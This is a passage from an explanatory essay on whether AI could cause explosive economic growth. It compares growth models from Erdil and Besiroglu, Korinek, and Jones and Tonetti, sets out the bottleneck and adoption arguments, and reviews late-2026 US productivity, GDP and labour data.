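Erdil and Besiroglu's other main argument is based on research. More AI workers can discover more ideas, and everybody can use an idea at once, so doubling all inputs can more than double output. This can offset the drag from resources that are fixed. Suppose land is so scarce that doubling all the machines and AI workers raises output by only 65 percent. On their estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, growth would still accelerate, because the threshold for acceleration is a rise of about 60 percent.

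That result depends on whether other inputs can make up for the fixed one. If land or some mineral had an elasticity of substitution below 1 with everything else, the gain from each doubling would shrink as the economy grew and eventually fall below the threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu list land, energy and capital as possible bottlenecks, but object that sceptics rarely calculate how soon these would stop growth. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

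The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls the explosive growth result a trivial consequence of assuming that society can accumulate every input. The result does depend mostly on this assumption, but the assumption could be true. Whether factories can make capable robots is an engineering question that can't be answered with a growth model.

Explosive growth might not require full automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations with the GATE model in which growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The simulations assume an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, the same value that Körding and Marinescu use to argue that the gains from AI are bounded. The two models' results must therefore differ because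 of other assumptions, such as how fast workers, machines and computing can respond.

Past automation gives some reason to doubt forecasts of faster growth. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy points out that machines took over work throughout the twentieth century while US growth stayed at about 2 percent. Suppose society automates 1 percent of research tasks each year and the freed workers help with the rest. If every task also gets 1 percent harder each year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays steady. Growth speeds up only if automation becomes much faster or reaches every task.

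Besiroglu replies that AI could automate many tasks at once, whereas earlier machines each automated a few and forced firms to reorganise around them. This argument is stronger for desk work, where one program can learn many tasks, than for robots, which still need different hardware for different jobs. A shortage of physical labour would also make automating it more profitable, as in Restrepo's model, but Clancy answers that investors have always had this incentive. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent, both assuming AI that can do most or all human tasks.

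| Forecast | Physical work | Capital | Growth | What drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moll and Imas | Some inputs and tasks probably stay scarce | Firms may not invest enough | 4% to 5% as a baseline for 10 to 15 years | All five conditions must hold |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | People do it, with no better robots | Grows by about 15% a year | 15.4% in 2030 | Fast adoption and very fast investment |
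| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | Machines take it over slowly | A fifth of output goes into investment | 2.5% by 2075 | Low elasticity between tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer pattern | All machines improve like computers | A fifth of output goes into investment | 9.6% by 2040 | Speed at which machines improve |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI can replace workers in most or all tasks | Investment makes both capital and workers | Over 30%, with about even odds this century | Society can accumulate labour |

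Charles Jones co-wrote both the Anthropic scenarios and the study of past automation, so these two sources are less independent than they look.

### When goods multiply and GDP doesn't

Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. This doesn't necessarily contradict Moll and Imas, because physical output and GDP can grow at very different rates.

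Real GDP growth is an average of growth across products, weighted by spending, as in the earlier example of Baumol's cost disease. The economist Philip Trammell applies this rule to an economy with self-replicating robots.

When robots make a good abundant, its price falls, and if people don't want much more of it, they spend the savings on something else. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, notes that another doubling of farm productivity would barely raise GDP, because food production is already a small part of the economy.

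Suppose people spend half their money on goods that robots make and half on services that only people can provide. The quantity of goods doubles every year, the quantity of services grows by 2 percent a year, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5.

| Year | Goods | Share of spending on goods | Growth in total consumption | Total consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 50% | 36% | 1 |
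| 3 | 8 | 12% | 10% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 4% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 2% | 2.4 |

After ten years, people have about a thousand times as many goods, but measured consumption has risen only 2.4-fold and is growing at its old rate. Most spending goes to nurses, teachers and others whose work robots can't replace. With an elasticity above 1, people would spend a growing share on robot-made goods, and measured growth would stay high.

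Trammell concludes that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion of prosperity without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse. The reverse could happen because GDP includes investment. If factories mostly made more factories for a decade, GDP could soar while households got few extra goods.

This removes part of the conflict between the forecasts. Steel and machinery output could eventually double every year while GDP grew 4 percent a year, if people spent most of their money on things that stayed scarce. The forecasts still conflict for the early years, when physical goods take up a large share of spending and investment is high. If Binder's industrial boom began before 2033, Moll and Imas would probably lose their bet.

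Measured GDP also misses some gains. A free AI tutor adds little to GDP even if it is better than one that used to cost $50 an hour. Moll and Imas agree that GDP may understate how much AI improves people's lives, so slow GDP growth would not prove that AI had done little.

### People and organisations

Institutions and habits could slow growth even if robots were cheap. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly. But a hospital that buys an AI system still has to decide who checks its advice, who is liable for mistakes and how to change the staff's routines.

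Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's work on the economics of transformative AI, also stresses adoption. He told NPR that AI will have no economic impact if it "can do amazing things but nobody uses it" (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*, 2026). Korinek's model always multiplies the share of tasks AI can do by the share of the time people use it. Halving adoption therefore has the same effect on output as halving capability, so economists can't tell from GDP figures alone which of the two is holding growth back.

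More detailed evidence could separate physical limits from institutional ones.

| Evidence | If the limit is physical | If the limit is institutional |
|---|---|---|
| The same project in two countries | Similar delays in both | Long delays only where rules or habits differ |
| Where projects lose time | Building, testing, waiting for parts | Permits, negotiations, retraining |
| Prices | Scarce machines and manual workers become expensive | Machines are available, but approved sites gain value |
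| Work that needs no robot | AI spreads quickly | AI spreads slowly here too |
| Emergencies | Suspending the rules saves little time | Suspending the rules saves a lot |

The row about work that needs no robot gives the best evidence so far for the institutional view. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, AI was in significant use for 14 percent of the economy's tasks, but people used it only about 10 percent of the time they did those tasks. A lack of robots can't explain why office workers still write reports themselves when AI could draft them. The 10 percent figure is a rough judgement based on surveys of firms from late 2025, and adoption may have risen quickly since.

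A third possible cause of slow adoption is that AI isn't yet good enough at the work, which is easy to confuse with institutional resistance. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does tasks with checkable answers and how well it does open-ended ones. A firm that refuses to let AI handle its customers may be stuck in its habits, or it may have found that the AI makes too many mistakes. New management could fix the first problem, but only better AI could fix the second.

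Evidence for physical limits is stronger in the building boom. Memory prices have risen tenfold and there is a long queue for gas turbines, as one would expect if factories can't keep up with demand. The blocked pipeline in New Mexico is an institutional limit in the same industry. Which kind of limit matters more can also change. If offices adopted AI quickly over the next few years, the institutional limit on desk work would weaken, and a shortage of builders and machines would matter more.

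Slow adoption of AI in offices doesn't show that robots would spread slowly. A robot that fills an existing warehouse job may require less reorganisation than an AI that changes how a whole department makes decisions. But robots can injure people, so regulators and insurers may be stricter about them.

### The US economy in late 2026

The latest US figures don't show a productivity explosion. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years.

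Productivity growth of around 2 percent in late 2026 is strong evidence that AI has not yet transformed the whole economy, despite its successes in mathematics and programming. It is much weaker evidence about the future, because it fits Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario and their extreme one almost equally well. Their three scenarios all start from the same state in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027.

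Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that GDP growth rose to an estimated annual rate of 4.3 percent, or about 1.1 percent over the three months, helped by consumer spending and business investment in the AI build-out. One quarter's growth does not confirm Moll and Imas's figure of 4 to 5 percent, which is about growth over 10 to 15 years.

When a company builds a data centre, its spending on concrete, wiring and wages counts towards GDP before the centre does any AI work. Such spending would raise GDP for a while even if the AI turned out to be useless, and growth would slow once the spending stopped rising. The data-centre boom shows that investors will pay for physical capacity on a large scale, which Moll and Imas's third condition requires. But most of this capacity is for computing, so the boom is only weak evidence about whether they would do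 the same for robot factories.

If cheap intelligence makes physical work more valuable, some office jobs should disappear while jobs on building sites increase. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports two Goldman Sachs estimates that seem to fit this bottleneck argument. Construction work tied to data centres accounts for 319,000 more jobs than the earlier trend would predict, and companies have attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The bank also sees AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

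The numbers, about 0.2 and 0.1 percent of the American workforce, are too small to establish this. Companies may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning it when it was the real cause. The construction jobs come mainly from the demand for data centres, not from AI making builders more productive. The figures don't show that laid-off designers became electricians, and many of the construction jobs will end once the data centres are built.

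The wider labour market shows no sign of mass displacement. U.S. unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, although hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That rate is close to the 3.8 percent that Korinek and colleagues treat as normal and far below the 12 percent in their extreme scenario.

Workers' share of income has fallen, as all three scenarios predict. The International Business Times (2026), in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*, reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Korinek and colleagues start from a labour share of 60 percent, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The share was falling long before chatbots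 existed, so it is hard to say how much of the latest decline is due to AI.

In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how quickly AI improves, spreads and raises productivity. Wages will be better evidence than GDP of whether physical work is a bottleneck. In the extreme scenario, AI raises pay in manual and other non-cognitive jobs by about 50 percent relative to pay in cognitive jobs. If AI spread through offices and relative pay did not shift this way, physical work would probably not be the main limit, unless robots had already begun to relieve the shortage. A rise only among builders of data centres would be weaker evidence of a bottleneck, because any construction boom raises builders' pay.
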